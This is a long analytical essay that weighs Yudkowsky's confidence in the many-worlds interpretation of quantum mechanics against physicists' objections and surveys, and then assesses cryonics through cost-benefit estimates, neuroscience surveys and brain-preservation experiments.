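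Textbooks deal with it by adding a second law, the collapse postulate. When a measurement occurs, the wavefunction stops following the Schrödinger equation and jumps at random to one of the two terms, with probabilities given by the Born rule. The postulate works very well in the laboratory, but it doesn't specify what counts as a measurement. A detector consists of atoms that each obey the Schrödinger equation, so it is unclear why the detector as a whole should stop obeying it.

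Everett kept the Schrödinger equation and dropped the collapse. Both terms of the superposition remain, and in each an observer sees a single result. Decoherence keeps the two observers from noticing each other. A detector disturbs its surroundings, including the air and light, differently depending on what it shows, so the two terms soon differ in the states of a vast number of particles. After that, neither has any measurable effect on the other. Supporters call the terms worlds, or branches. According to Quanta Magazine, physicists largely ignored the proposal until Bryce DeWitt explained it in *Physics Today* in 1970.

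The case for many-worlds is mostly about simplicity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, last revised June 2026), the physicist Lev Vaidman argues that the theory keeps every law of standard quantum mechanics except the most troublesome one, collapse, which is random and seems to act at a distance. He points out that no other known law of physics has either feature. Vaidman supports many-worlds, though he reports its critics at length.

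The obvious objection is that an enormous number of invisible worlds seems to violate Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more than one needs. Yudkowsky wrote the essay *Decoherence is Simple* to answer it. He and Vaidman both think that the razor applies to laws rather than objects. Atomic theory, for example, adds trillions of trillions of objects to a glass of water, but nobody considers it extravagant for that reason. In the formal version of the razor, every extra bit needed to write down a theory's laws halves its probability before any evidence is considered. A collapse postulate that took 20 bits would make a theory about a million times less probable than the same theory without it.

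### Yudkowsky's argument in 2008

In *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*, Yudkowsky compares collapse to a rule that all electrons behave in a certain way unless they belong to an entangled system that weighs more than a gram, a gratuitous exception that he says nobody would propose. Physicists have found superpositions in steadily larger objects, and he sees no reason to expect the pattern to stop before it reaches people. He concludes that the laws we already have imply other versions of ourselves. He thinks that anyone who asks whether some unknown law might leave only one world is picking one possibility out of zillions for sentimental reasons.

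His second argument comes from relativity. Suppose two people who are light years apart each measure one of a pair of entangled photons, which share a single wavefunction. Each gets one of two results with equal probability. If they set their instruments 20 degrees apart, their results match only about 12 per cent of the time over many such pairs. A theorem by the physicist John Bell shows that no theory can reproduce all such correlations if each photon's results are fixed from the start and neither measurement affects the other. Yudkowsky concluded that if every measurement has only one result, something has to travel faster than light, which special relativity forbids. In many-worlds, both results occur in both places, and they don't have to be matched up until the two people meet to compare them.

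Specialists dispute this second argument more than Yudkowsky's tone suggests. Vaidman agrees with the main point, that Bell's theorem assumes each measurement has a single result and so doesn't apply to many-worlds. But he also reports that physicists and philosophers have no consensus on whether collapse involves action at a distance, and that even some supporters of many-worlds think Bell's reasoning applies to their theory.

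Yudkowsky thought a single world was about as likely as finding that spinning black holes violate the conservation of angular momentum. He called many-worlds "an obvious fact" for anyone who understands basic quantum physics, relativity and the mathematics of Occam's razor. He thought physicists had failed to accept it because collapse happened to come first and became entrenched, and because many did not understand the razor. He could say so plainly because he was not an academic and had no senior colleagues to offend.

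He did list ways he might be wrong. A new law might be too weak to detect in small systems but have large effects in big ones, or his argument from relativity might contain a hidden assumption. He also admitted that nobody could explain the Born rule. But he gave these possibilities almost no weight because he saw no specific evidence for any of them.

### Where the probabilities come from

In the electron example, the measurement produces two branches. The correct probabilities for the two results are 1/3 and 2/3, but if both observers are equally real, it seems natural to give each result 1/2. Repeating the experiment makes the problem worse. After 100 electrons there are 2¹⁰⁰ branches, and most of them contain close to 50 "up" results, while laboratories find about 33. Supporters of many-worlds therefore have to explain why the squared amplitude of a branch, often called its weight, should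 matter more than the number of branches.

Mitchell Porter, a persistent critic of Yudkowsky's physics on LessWrong, opened his comment on *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* with this objection. He wrote that all the predictive power of quantum theory lies in the Born probabilities, and that without them many-worlds is only a qualitative picture of the world. A deeper difficulty, which Vaidman considers arguably the most serious for the theory, is that if every result is certain to happen, it is hard to see what a probability of 1/3 could be a probability of.

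Vaidman answers the deeper difficulty with a thought experiment. The experimenter takes a sleeping pill before the measurement, and while she sleeps, assistants move her to room A or room B depending on the result. When she wakes, before she opens her eyes, she doesn't know which room she is in. There is a fact about where she is, so she can sensibly assign a probability to each room. The philosopher David Albert objects that this uncertainty comes too late, because a scientist needs probabilities before the experiment, not just after it. Vaidman and a colleague reply that before the measurement she can still place a rational bet on behalf of all her successors.

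Vaidman gets the right numbers by splitting the heavier branch. Someone in the "down" branch makes a second measurement with two equally weighted results, which turns one branch of weight 2/3 into two of weight 1/3. There are now three branches of equal weight, and if equal weights mean equal probabilities, each has a probability of 1/3. Only one of them contains the result "up", so the probability of "up" is 1/3, as the Born rule requires. The second measurement should not matter to anyone who cares only about the first. But the argument works only if probability depends on weight, and Vaidman accepts that he has to postulate this.

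David Deutsch tried to avoid such a postulate in 1999 by starting from how a rational person would bet. Someone who is indifferent between 20 dollars in the "up" branches and 10 dollars in all branches in effect gives "up" a probability of 1/2. Deutsch argued that anyone with coherent preferences must bet in proportion to the weights. The philosopher David Wallace later spelled out the assumptions, including that an agent's preferences stay consistent over time and that the agent doesn't care how finely the world branches. Critics first called the reasoning circular and later attacked the assumptions. Most recent papers on the argument are critical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

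Yudkowsky was himself suspicious of Deutsch's approach. He was more interested in Hanson's suggestion that large branches "mangle" very small ones, so that the surviving observers see roughly the Born probabilities. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought this could not work, because someone could toss a biased quantum coin 100 times and record every result in many secure places, which should protect even a tiny branch from the larger ones. Hanson replied that the records would not be secure against mangling, but the commenter was not persuaded.

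Defenders of many-worlds have a better reply, which doesn't depend on any of these derivations. The philosopher David Papineau argues that the theory is at no disadvantage, because the other interpretations don't explain the Born rule either. Yudkowsky similarly told Porter that it is simpler to assume the Born probabilities than to assume both the probabilities and a collapse that they control.

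This reply saves many-worlds from refutation, but it weakens the claim that simplicity settles the matter. The million-to-one advantage in the earlier example came from comparing a theory with the same theory plus an extra law. If many-worlds also needs an extra assumption before it can predict anything, the comparison is between two additions, and there is no agreed way to measure their lengths. Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker, who study the foundations of physics, accept that the postulates of many-worlds are economical but argue that this is irrelevant as long as those postulates alone don't account for what we experience. Porter went further and said that many-worlds does not yet qualify for a comparison limited to theories that already reproduce the experimental results.

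### How to pick out the branches

A wavefunction doesn't come with its branches marked. Take the case where a and b are equal, and define two new states of the electron, |+⟩ as an equal sum of up and down and |−⟩ as an equal difference. Do the same for the detector. A few lines of algebra show that

|up⟩|shows up⟩ + |down⟩|shows down⟩ = |+⟩|shows +⟩ + |−⟩|shows −⟩

The left side looks like two worlds in which the detector has a definite reading. The right side is the same wavefunction, but in each of its two terms the detector is in a superposition of readings. Critics ask what justifies saying that the first pair of worlds exists rather than the second. Physicists call this the preferred basis problem.

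Most supporters answer with decoherence. Forces between particles depend on where the particles are, so a state in which every large object has a definite position stays recognisable for a long time. But a state in which a detector is in two positions at once becomes entangled with its surroundings and breaks up almost immediately, much too fast for any creature to perceive it or live in it. Vaidman writes that, because of this research, people no longer consider the problem a serious objection. Hemmo and Shenker, however, argue that this answer requires adding the fact that forces act locally, and they count this addition against the theory's claim to be the simplest.

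Decoherence is also a matter of degree, so there is no exact moment at which one world becomes two and no exact number of worlds. Vaidman accepts a definition of "world" that is good enough for all practical purposes, just as people talk about cats without deciding whether a mouse that a cat has just swallowed is part of the cat. That seems reasonable for a word like "cat", but Porter was less satisfied with it for worlds, and complained that nothing in the theory identifies a world at one moment as the continuation of a world a moment earlier. Yudkowsky replied that he did not deny continuity and would write about it later.

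Porter's remaining objection in that exchange was about relativity, which Yudkowsky had counted as an argument for his own side. To describe a wavefunction for the whole universe, one normally has to say what is happening everywhere at a single moment, but according to relativity there is no such universal moment. Yudkowsky answered that the underlying process is local and treats all observers alike, so a description that does the same probably exists. Porter called that a hope. Philosophers have since worked on such descriptions, and the objection is now less troublesome, but in 2008 Yudkowsky was treating unfinished work as a minor detail.

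### The options left out

Porter's later LessWrong post, *Debugging the quantum physics sequence*, discusses how all this affects the rest of Yudkowsky's essays. He says the big mistake is the claim that many-worlds is obviously correct, which he distinguishes from the claim that it is correct. The essays offer readers a choice between many-worlds and collapse. If those were the only options, every weakness of collapse would count in favour of many-worlds. LessWrong's summary, *Quantum Physics and Many Worlds*, still describes the dispute as mainly between Everett and Copenhagen.

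Pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie suggested in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, is one of several alternatives to many-worlds. In this theory, every particle always has a definite position and a wave guides it. There is one world, no collapse, and no randomness in the laws, but the wave can connect distant particles instantly. Yudkowsky replied under his essay that the wave has to be real to guide the particles, and that it already contains all the branches and the people in them. On his view, the particles only add a label to one branch. Several readers pointed out that this assumes a wave can think as long as it has the right pattern. Someone who believes that people consist of particles would not accept that, and physics has not settled this question about consciousness.

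Many-worlds and pilot-wave theory both assume that the wavefunction describes something real, which QBists and supporters of relational quantum mechanics reject. QBists hold that a wavefunction expresses one person's expectations about future experiences. Carlo Rovelli proposed the relational view in 1996, and on that view a system has a quantum state only in relation to some other system. If the wavefunction is only information, its collapse is no stranger than a forecaster's 30 per cent chance of rain becoming a certainty when it starts to rain. Yudkowsky dismissed such views as a "Get Out of Jail Free card", because he thought that equations could not predict so well unless they described reality. That is a fair challenge, and supporters of these views have to say what the information is about. But it is a philosophical argument about what theories are for, and someone who understands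 Occam's razor can still reject this argument.

Porter's main example was retrocausal theory, in which influences also travel backwards in time. In John Cramer's transactional interpretation, a source sends a wave forwards in time, a possible absorber sends one back, and the exchange results in a single event. Each influence stays within the limits of relativity, but together they look like action at a distance. Cramer's supporters have no exact derivation of the Born rule, but Porter thought they had as good a hint as anyone, since the rule multiplies the wavefunction by a quantity that is, roughly, the same wavefunction with time reversed. Yudkowsky had mentioned retrocausality only to show how desperate believers in a single world had become.

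Retrocausal theory also has difficulties. A commenter under Porter's post described an objection by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, in which a particle can take path a or path b with equal probability. One detector stands on path a, and a second one behind it swings over to path b only if the first detects nothing. Whenever the second detector can send a wave back from path b, the particle is certain to arrive there, but the strength of the wave corresponds to a probability of only 1/2. Supporters have proposed repairs, and physicists disagree about whether they work.

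Porter was not neutral, and another commenter accused him of hiding his true motive, a belief that quantum effects explain consciousness. Porter answered that his idea about consciousness depended on entanglement, which also exists in many-worlds. He added that he did not especially favor retrocausal theories and had chosen them as the clearest example of what Yudkowsky left out. These alternatives exist regardless of his motive.

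### An experiment that could refute it

Deutsch and other supporters compare many-worlds to Copernican astronomy. Both enlarge the universe, both follow from taking simple equations seriously, and in both cases, supporters say, people resist because they want to be at the centre. Aaronson concedes much of this in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, agreeing that many-worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics if the theory applies to the whole universe and nobody ever discovers anything new.

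But Aaronson finds the inference "brittle". It is quite easy to describe a discovery that would get rid of the other worlds, but hard to think of one that would put the earth back at the centre of the solar system. Dirk Bouwmeester and his colleagues had proposed putting a small mirror into a superposition of two positions, so that its gravitational field would be in a superposition as well. Quantum mechanics predicts that the two possibilities will interfere, combining like overlapping waves. If some fundamental process prevented this, there would no longer be any reason to believe in the other worlds.

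The novelist Greg Egan, commenting on the post, pointed out that gravity might spoil the interference just as stray air molecules do, without any change to the Schrödinger equation. Aaronson agreed, but thought this would make little difference. If the branches could never recombine even in principle, physicists could explain everything they see without mentioning copies of themselves, and he would feel no pressure to believe in them.

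Yudkowsky generally answered such worries by saying that one should not single out an unknown law without a specific reason. Aaronson's reason was gravity, the one force that physicists still do not know how to combine with quantum mechanics except in special cases. Nobody has tested quantum mechanics in conditions where the gravity of a superposed object matters. Aaronson was not sceptical of the theory in general. He had bet $100,000 that large quantum computers are possible, and he expected the mirror experiment to confirm the theory. But he would not give odds much more informative than 50/50 on whether superposition extends all the way up to everyday life.

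Defenders say the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts new physics. Vaidman notes that physicists have looked for the small violations of energy conservation that collapse theories predict, have found none, and have ruled out some of those theories. In 2023 a group reported a superposition involving about 10¹⁶ atoms in a vibrating device that Vaidman considers borderline macroscopic. A decisive test would have to make two visibly different states of a large object interfere, which physicists are still far from being able to do.

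Each successful interference experiment counts against physical collapse at the scale tested, as supporters of many-worlds would hope. It doesn't count against pilot-wave theory or the information-based views, whose supporters expect the same interference, so the likelihood ratio between them and many-worlds is about 1. Wallace sees indirect evidence for many-worlds in physicists' struggle to extend pilot-wave and collapse theories to quantum field theory, the framework that combines quantum mechanics with special relativity. In 2025 a group studying how particles tunnel through barriers argued that the speeds they measured did not fit pilot-wave theory. But Vaidman and Wallace both think that no realistic experiment can distinguish pilot-wave theory from many-worlds.

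Aaronson's second complaint is about the charge that non-believers are parochial. Anyone can imagine looking down on the solar system from a spaceship and seeing that the earth is one planet among several, but nobody can step outside the wavefunction of the universe. The nearest equivalent would be an experiment that puts another person into a superposition of two states of mind and then makes those states interfere. He was not confident that this is possible with a conscious being, even in principle. Since the subject involves unsolved questions about consciousness, he thought people should be very reluctant to call the answer obvious and everyone who disagrees an idiot.

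### What physicists believe

The first polls were small and informal. In 1997 the physicist Max Tegmark asked 48 people at a conference in Maryland for their favourite interpretation, and many-worlds came second to Copenhagen with 17 per cent. He admitted that some people had voted more than once and that many had abstained. Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger ran the 2011 conference poll, in which many-worlds got 18 per cent, and published it in *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (2013). The respondents were mostly physicists and could choose more than one answer. Information-based views came second, and nobody chose pilot-wave theory. Zeilinger had organised the conference and holds an information-based view himself, so the guest list may have affected the result.

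*Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (2013) describes how a second group gave the same questionnaire to people at a conference in Bielefeld, "Quantum Theory Without Observers III". They wanted to show that views hardly represented in the Austrian poll were common elsewhere. A poll of a single conference mainly reflects who was invited. Perhaps the most useful finding of the Austrian poll, reported by Schlosshauer and colleagues, was that 58 per cent thought personal philosophical prejudice plays a large role in the choice of an interpretation.

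*Nature*'s 2025 survey was much larger. The journal e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published papers involving quantum mechanics, and also invited attendees of a centenary meeting on the island of Heligoland (Gibney, 2025, *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*). The replies came to about 7 per cent of the number e-mailed, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented. The main question was which interpretation "provides the best interpretation of quantum phenomena and interactions".

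| Interpretation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Information-based (epistemic) | 17% |
| Many-worlds | 15% |
| Pilot-wave | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |
| Relational | 4% |
| Other views | 10% |
| None of these, or unknown | 4% |
| No interpretation needed | 2% |

*Nature* wrongly grouped many-worlds with "consistent histories", a related approach without branching worlds, and later published a correction. Only three respondents wrote that they preferred consistent histories, so the mistake probably had little effect on the survey's results.

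The 24 per cent of respondents who considered their favourite interpretation correct were spread over several interpretations. In *Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality*, the physics forum contributor DrChinese read the figures for each interpretation off *Nature*'s chart and estimated that confident supporters of many-worlds made up 3 per cent of the whole sample. If that is right, only about one in five of the researchers who prefer many-worlds consider it correct.

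Other answers suggest even more distance from Yudkowsky's position. Many-worlds, as he understands it, requires the wavefunction to describe physical reality completely, and only 17 per cent of those who answered that question thought it did. Three quarters of respondents expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics. Scientific American reported that 48 per cent called it meaningless to ask whether an unobserved electron goes through both of two slits.

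The survey does support part of what Yudkowsky said about physicists. Copenhagen was least popular among those who had researched the foundations or philosophy of quantum mechanics, at 20 per cent, and most popular among experimenters, at almost half. Elise Crull, a philosopher of physics, told Gibney that she had the feeling physicists "haven't reflected". Copenhagen's lead is weak evidence for an outsider if many of its supporters have never needed to think about the alternatives.

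People who work on foundations defend every option in the table, often after decades of study and with knowledge of Occam's razor, so thinking about the interpretations doesn't necessarily lead people to agree with Yudkowsky. If many-worlds had less support only because older physicists were trained in the Copenhagen interpretation, one might expect younger ones to be converging on it. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke down *Nature*'s results by career stage and found a diversity of views in every generation.

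### How sure anyone should be

Belief in many-worlds is very weak evidence of poor judgment. The interpretation has a long history in physics and serious supporters, and people who reject it also have to accept something strange, whether an undefined collapse, instant influences between distant particles or a theory that isn't meant to describe the world. A critic who treats many-worlds as a rationalist eccentricity comparable to homeopathy is mistaken about physics.

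It is harder to say how much confidence the evidence allows, but multiplying two probabilities gives a rough estimate. Many-worlds is true only if the Schrödinger equation holds at every scale, which Aaronson put at about 50 per cent. Suppose that, if the equation does hold, many-worlds has a 70 per cent chance of being right and all the other interpretations share the rest. The product is 35 per cent. Someone less worried about gravity might raise the first probability to 90 per cent and get 63 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, both probabilities would have to be at least 99 per cent. For the second, that would mean near certainty that pilot-wave theory and the information-based views are wrong, which no experiment has come close to showing.

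Yudkowsky's arguments are good enough to justify preferring many-worlds. They give much weaker support to his claim that it is as secure as a conservation law, and he could have seen this in 2008, because the main gaps were visible in his own essay or in the comments under it. His mistakes were to treat the defeat of one rival interpretation as the defeat of all of them, and to attribute experts' disagreement to their failings. He made things worse by using many-worlds as an anchor belief to rank how well other people reason. At a credence of 0.63 in many-worlds, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the people this test marks down are right to reject it.

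One reader noticed the problem at the time. After working through the essays, he wrote that many-worlds now seemed obvious, and that it was almost too good to be true that he understood what brilliant physicists could not. He observed that commenters who already had another picture of quantum mechanics were less convinced. He still thought Yudkowsky was right, but was suspicious of himself "for believing the first believable explanation I met".

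## Cryonics

A person can bet on cryonics while thinking revival is unlikely, so holding a contract is not a sign of overconfidence in the way that Yudkowsky's near certainty about many-worlds was. To judge people who have signed up, an outsider needs to know how likely they think revival is and whether the science supports that estimate.

### The procedure

Brain cells begin to break down from lack of oxygen soon after the heart stops, so a cryonics team tries to start as soon as possible after a doctor has declared death. The team cools the body, keeps the blood moving with a pump, and then replaces the blood with a cold solution. Ordinary freezing would form ice crystals that tear tissue apart, so the team adds cryoprotectants, chemicals that work like antifreeze and replace much of the water. With enough cryoprotectant and fast enough cooling, the liquid in the tissue hardens into a glass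 without forming crystals, a process called vitrification. The team then puts the body or head into liquid nitrogen at −196 °C.

Vitrification is meant to prevent ice damage, but it causes damage of its own. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, list six hazards: cryoprotectants are toxic, cells shrink when they are added and swell when they are removed, some ice may still form, the vitrified tissue can crack, and cold itself injures cells. The brain is especially prone to shrinking because water leaves it through the blood vessel walls faster than cryoprotectant can enter. According to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a critical review of recent work, a brain can lose half its weight or more, and practitioners take this as a sign that the perfusion went well.

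A newer method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, starts with a chemical fixative that holds the brain's structure in place by linking its proteins together. The cryoprotectant can then be added slowly enough to avoid the shrinking. But the fixative is lethal, so the method seems useless for keeping anyone alive. Fight Aging!'s *Large Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Won Using a Method of Vitrifixation* gives the supporters' answer that fixation means death by contemporary standards but not necessarily by information-theoretic ones.

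In the information-theoretic sense, a person is dead only when the structures that encode memory and personality are so badly damaged that no possible technology could work out what they were. Supporters of cryonics claim that a well-preserved brain still contains this information, just as a shredded letter still contains its text, though reading it may take years. Future doctors might repair the brain, or scan it and run a copy on a computer (whole-brain emulation).

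### What has to go right

Preserving the brain is only one of the steps. The figures below are invented for illustration, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the steps above it have.

| Step | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| A team reaches the patient in time | 50% |
| The procedure preserves memory and personality | 30% |
| Someone eventually develops the technology for revival | 50% |
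| The patient is still in storage by then | 40% |
| People at that time choose to revive the patient | 70% |

Multiplying the five estimates gives a chance of 2.1 per cent. The result is very sensitive to small changes in them. Raising each one by a fifth gives 5.2 per cent, and lowering each by a fifth gives 0.7 per cent.

The steps are not independent, which can help the supporters' case. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a comment thread about cryonics on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that any society able to repair brains cell by cell would probably be rich, so it could more easily afford to take in the people in storage. He added that those people could wait through hard times, since delay doesn't hurt them. Someone who judged the last step by how willing people are to pay for strangers today would therefore underestimate its probability.

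The table leaves out whether the revived person would be the same person. When a commenter pressed him on this, Sandberg replied that people who care about their memories and relationships continuing might value revival even if there is no fact of the matter about identity. He said he had defended a version of this view when the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer grilled him. Someone who disagrees would need to add a step for identity to the table, with a low probability if the plan is emulation.

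### When a contract pays

Providers have recently charged about $30,000 to $200,000, depending on the company and whether it stores the whole body or only the head. Most customers pay through life insurance. About a decade ago, a commenter on Practical Ethics wrote that membership at Alcor, a provider in Arizona, cost $775 a year plus premiums on a policy of $80,000 to $200,000. Sandberg said he paid a few pounds a month. A policy with such a small premium will usually expire before a typical customer dies, and then it pays for nothing.

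Suppose cryonics costs a customer $100,000 in total. She expects to live 50 more years if it works, and values each year at $100,000, which is within the range health economists use for a year of healthy life. Revival is then worth $5 million to her, so the contract is worth buying if the probability of revival is above 2 per cent ($100,000 divided by $5 million). At the 2.1 per cent from the example above, she should sign up, even though she is almost 98 per cent sure that she will never be revived.

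The break-even probability changes with the price and with the value she puts on a second life:

| Price | Revival worth $1 million | Revival worth $5 million | Revival worth $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 3% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| $100,000 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| $200,000 | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |

Signing up for cryonics is therefore weak evidence of credulity. A careful person who loves life can buy the same contract as a credulous one while thinking revival is unlikely, and an outsider cannot tell from the contract how likely the buyer thinks it is.

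The weakness of the wager is in the right-hand column. Nobody has yet been revived, so a buyer can value a revived life at $50 million, or at $1 billion by assuming that future medicine will also have cured ageing. At $1 billion, a $100,000 contract is worth buying if the chance of success is above 1 in 10,000. People cannot tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance for an event that has never happened, so the calculation would justify almost any purchase. The value could also be negative, if the patient woke with brain damage or in a cruel society.

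A buyer could check the value she puts on a cryonics contract by asking whether she would spend $100,000 of her family's money on a cancer treatment with a 2 per cent chance of giving her fifty more years. Many people would, though many others would rather leave the money to their children. The commenter who quoted Alcor's fees expected that a young man who had signed up might have to cancel once he had a mortgage and a baby.

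The probabilities are also easy to overstate. Robert Ettinger, whose book launched cryonics in the 1960s, thought it might become the universal standard of end-of-life care within five years, according to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*. He considered the damage from simple freezing probably repairable, and imagined "huge surgeon-machines, working 24 hours a day for decades or even centuries". Sandberg gave cryonics only "maybe 10%", but even that requires the five steps to average 63 per cent each. Whether 10% is reasonable depends largely on the second step, the only one with much experimental evidence.

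### What neuroscientists think

Cryonics can work only if memories survive without electrical activity in the brain, which stops at death. Long-term memories evidently do. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, cites an operation in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Patients wake with their memories and personality largely intact, as have some avalanche survivors whose hearts had stopped in the cold. Long-term memories must therefore be stored in a lasting physical structure. Short-term memories would probably be lost, according to the review.

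Neuroscientists disagree about which structures matter. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them in *What are memories made of?*. Of these, 33 specialised in the physical basis of memory and the rest had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. But they did not agree on what level of detail one would need to record to read a memory.

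In the question closest to cryonics, respondents estimated the probability that a brain successfully preserved by the aldehyde method would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41 per cent, but answers clustered around 75 per cent and 10 per cent. The median was 30 per cent among memory specialists and 50 per cent among the others, though there were so few specialists that the difference could be chance. Respondents tended to think that their colleagues shared their view.

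A second, more demanding question concerned an emulation that would behave as if it had the original animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 40 per cent, or 62 per cent if researchers could also record the living brain beforehand. The typical respondent gave even odds that someone will have emulated a human brain by about 2125, so a patient who died today might have to stay in storage for a century even if all went well.

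These numbers are probably less reliable than they look. Only 12 per cent of the specialists and 7 per cent of the others replied, and Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes biostasis, which includes cryonics and similar methods. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it shouldn't have attracted cryonics enthusiasts in particular. The main limitation for a prospective customer is that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues told respondents to imagine a laboratory animal and a flawless procedure, rather than an elderly person who dies in hospital several hours from the nearest team.

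Still, the result suggests that belief in cryonics is less contrarian than it would be if scientists dismissed the idea out of hand, as they are reputed to do. Many of the neuroscientists who answered take seriously the least intuitive premise of cryonics, that a lifeless brain could still contain a person's memories.

### What experiments have recovered

Until recently, nobody had got an adult mammal's brain tissue to work fully again after storage at these temperatures. *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification* (Pichugin, Fahy and Morin, 2006) had shown that slices of rat brain kept most of their structure and could restore the balance of potassium and sodium that living cells maintain. German and colleagues went much further with the mouse hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They soaked slices about a third of a millimetre thick in cryoprotectant,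 cooled them at around 130 °C per second and stored them for up to a week.

After rewarming, the neurons fired and passed signals to one another, though some had become harder to excite. The slices also showed long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of connections after rapid stimulation, which neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. In one pathway, the response rose to 138 per cent of its starting level, against 158 per cent in untreated slices. With only seven and eight slices in the two groups, that difference was not statistically significant.

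The team then tried whole mouse brains, still in the skull. When they raised the concentration of cryoprotectant gradually, as they had with the slices, the brains shrank to less than half their normal weight and never responded again. Alternating between cryoprotectant and a weaker solution kept the weight at about 70 per cent of normal. The final method yielded hippocampal tissue fit for testing in one run in three, and that tissue again showed long-term potentiation. The team did not revive any mice or test whether the brains retained anything the mice had learned.

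In BBC Science Focus' *We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing* (2026), German said the study was "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis", but that it refuted the objection that adult brain tissue is too fragile to preserve. According to the paper, the cooling technique is already close to its limit on tissue size. A human brain weighs about three thousand times as much as a mouse's, and its centre cannot cool nearly as fast. The experiments also started with healthy animals, whereas cryonics patients' brains deteriorate around the time of death, so the authors saw limited implications for cryonics.

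The only direct evidence that a memory can survive storage comes from roundworms, which still showed a learned behaviour after being vitrified and revived. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a 2026 paper co-written by one of the original experimenters, says that no independent group has repeated the result and that the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with a human's 86 billion.

For larger brains, researchers have mostly studied structure instead of function. In 2026, Greg Fahy, a cryobiologist who has spent decades on vitrification, and his colleagues released a preprint on rabbit brains and one human brain. The abstract in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* says that vitrification preserves the fine structure of a whole brain without a fixative. The review *Honey, I shrunk the brain* is more guarded. It accepts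 that synapses, the junctions between neurons, are visible in the images, but finds the tissue too compressed to follow each nerve fibre from a synapse back to its neuron. The compression might also hide torn membranes.

Partly removing the cryoprotectant from the rabbit brains made the neurons look more normal. When the team removed more of it, some neurons burst. The team says it has since solved this problem but hasn't yet published the evidence.

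### The minutes after death

The aldehyde method has passed the stricter test. In 2018 it won a prize for preserving the connections throughout a pig's brain, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*. The judges traced neurons through randomly chosen samples. However, the researchers began the procedure while the pig was anaesthetised but still alive, which would be illegal with a person.

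Nectome, a company that grew out of this work, has spent years adapting the method for use after death. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that pig brains kept their structure when blood washout began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, but showed clear cellular breakdown at around 18 minutes. Nectome works to a limit of 12 minutes. Future Timeline (2026) notes that the experiments recovered no brain activity or memory.

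One of Nectome's founders describes its results with human brains in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. The best case was a 46-year-old man who had died of ALS, a disease of the motor neurons, and had donated his body to research. The founder began preserving his brain about 90 minutes after his death, faster than emergency cryonics teams usually manage. Some regions received no fixative, and the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth judged that nobody could trace the connections between neurons even in a region that did. The same was true of every other human brain the founder had preserved after an appreciable delay. Nectome therefore gave up its plan to work with hospices and now intends to serve only people who choose a medically assisted death, so that a team can be waiting when they die.

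Nectome sells this service, and bad results for slower methods help its sales. But those results came from its own failed attempts and ruled out a much larger market, so it had little reason to invent them. Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund checked Nectome's newer results before recommending an investment of $550,000. He watched the preservation of a rat, had a laboratory at Berkeley image randomly chosen slices, and consulted neuroscientists. This outside check is less independent than it sounds, because the same fund supports MIRI and the organisation that runs LessWrong.

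Mike Darwin, a critic from inside cryonics, makes a similar case in *Decompacting Identity*. He writes that today's patients get suboptimal cryoprotection and that large amounts of ice form. Cold storage seems to do little harm to a brain that is already chemically fixed. *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, a 2026 study of donated human brains, found that grey matter looked much the same with and without cold storage, and that both sets of samples had the kind of damage expected after death.

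The example's 30 per cent for the second step is therefore too generous for an ordinary customer. If it falls to 5 per cent, the overall chance drops from 2.1 to 0.35 per cent, and a revival worth $5 million justifies paying only $17,500, which is less than the cheapest provider charges. A supporter can answer that the connections are "untraceable" only with today's microscopes, and that a future technology might reconstruct them from faint remains. The supporter may be right, but the founder of Nectome rejects this hope about unknown technology as a basis for selling the service. Because a brain's wiring can be ruined in many more ways than it can be preserved, the founder assumes that it is lost until someone shows otherwise.

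### The missing rebuttal

The Society for Cryobiology, the main scientific society in the field, regards storing the dead for later revival as speculation or hope rather than science. The neuroscientist Michael Hendricks argued in 2015 that a map of the connections between neurons falls far short of a mind. He pointed out that biologists had mapped every connection in the roundworm's nervous system decades earlier but still could not simulate the worm's behaviour.

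Supporters reply that hardly any critic has published a detailed technical argument that cryonics cannot work. Paul Crowley, a LessWrong contributor, looked for one in 2010 and reported finding none. Sandberg complained that much of the criticism was ill-informed, and that most people preferred to object on grounds of selfishness or overpopulation.

This silence is weak evidence. Scientists seldom write papers against ideas they consider hopeless or about obscure ideas that might have promise, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Cryobiologists also study how to bring living tissue back in working order, whereas supporters of cryonics claim only that the information survives. An expert can therefore be right that nobody knows how to revive a frozen mammal without addressing that claim.

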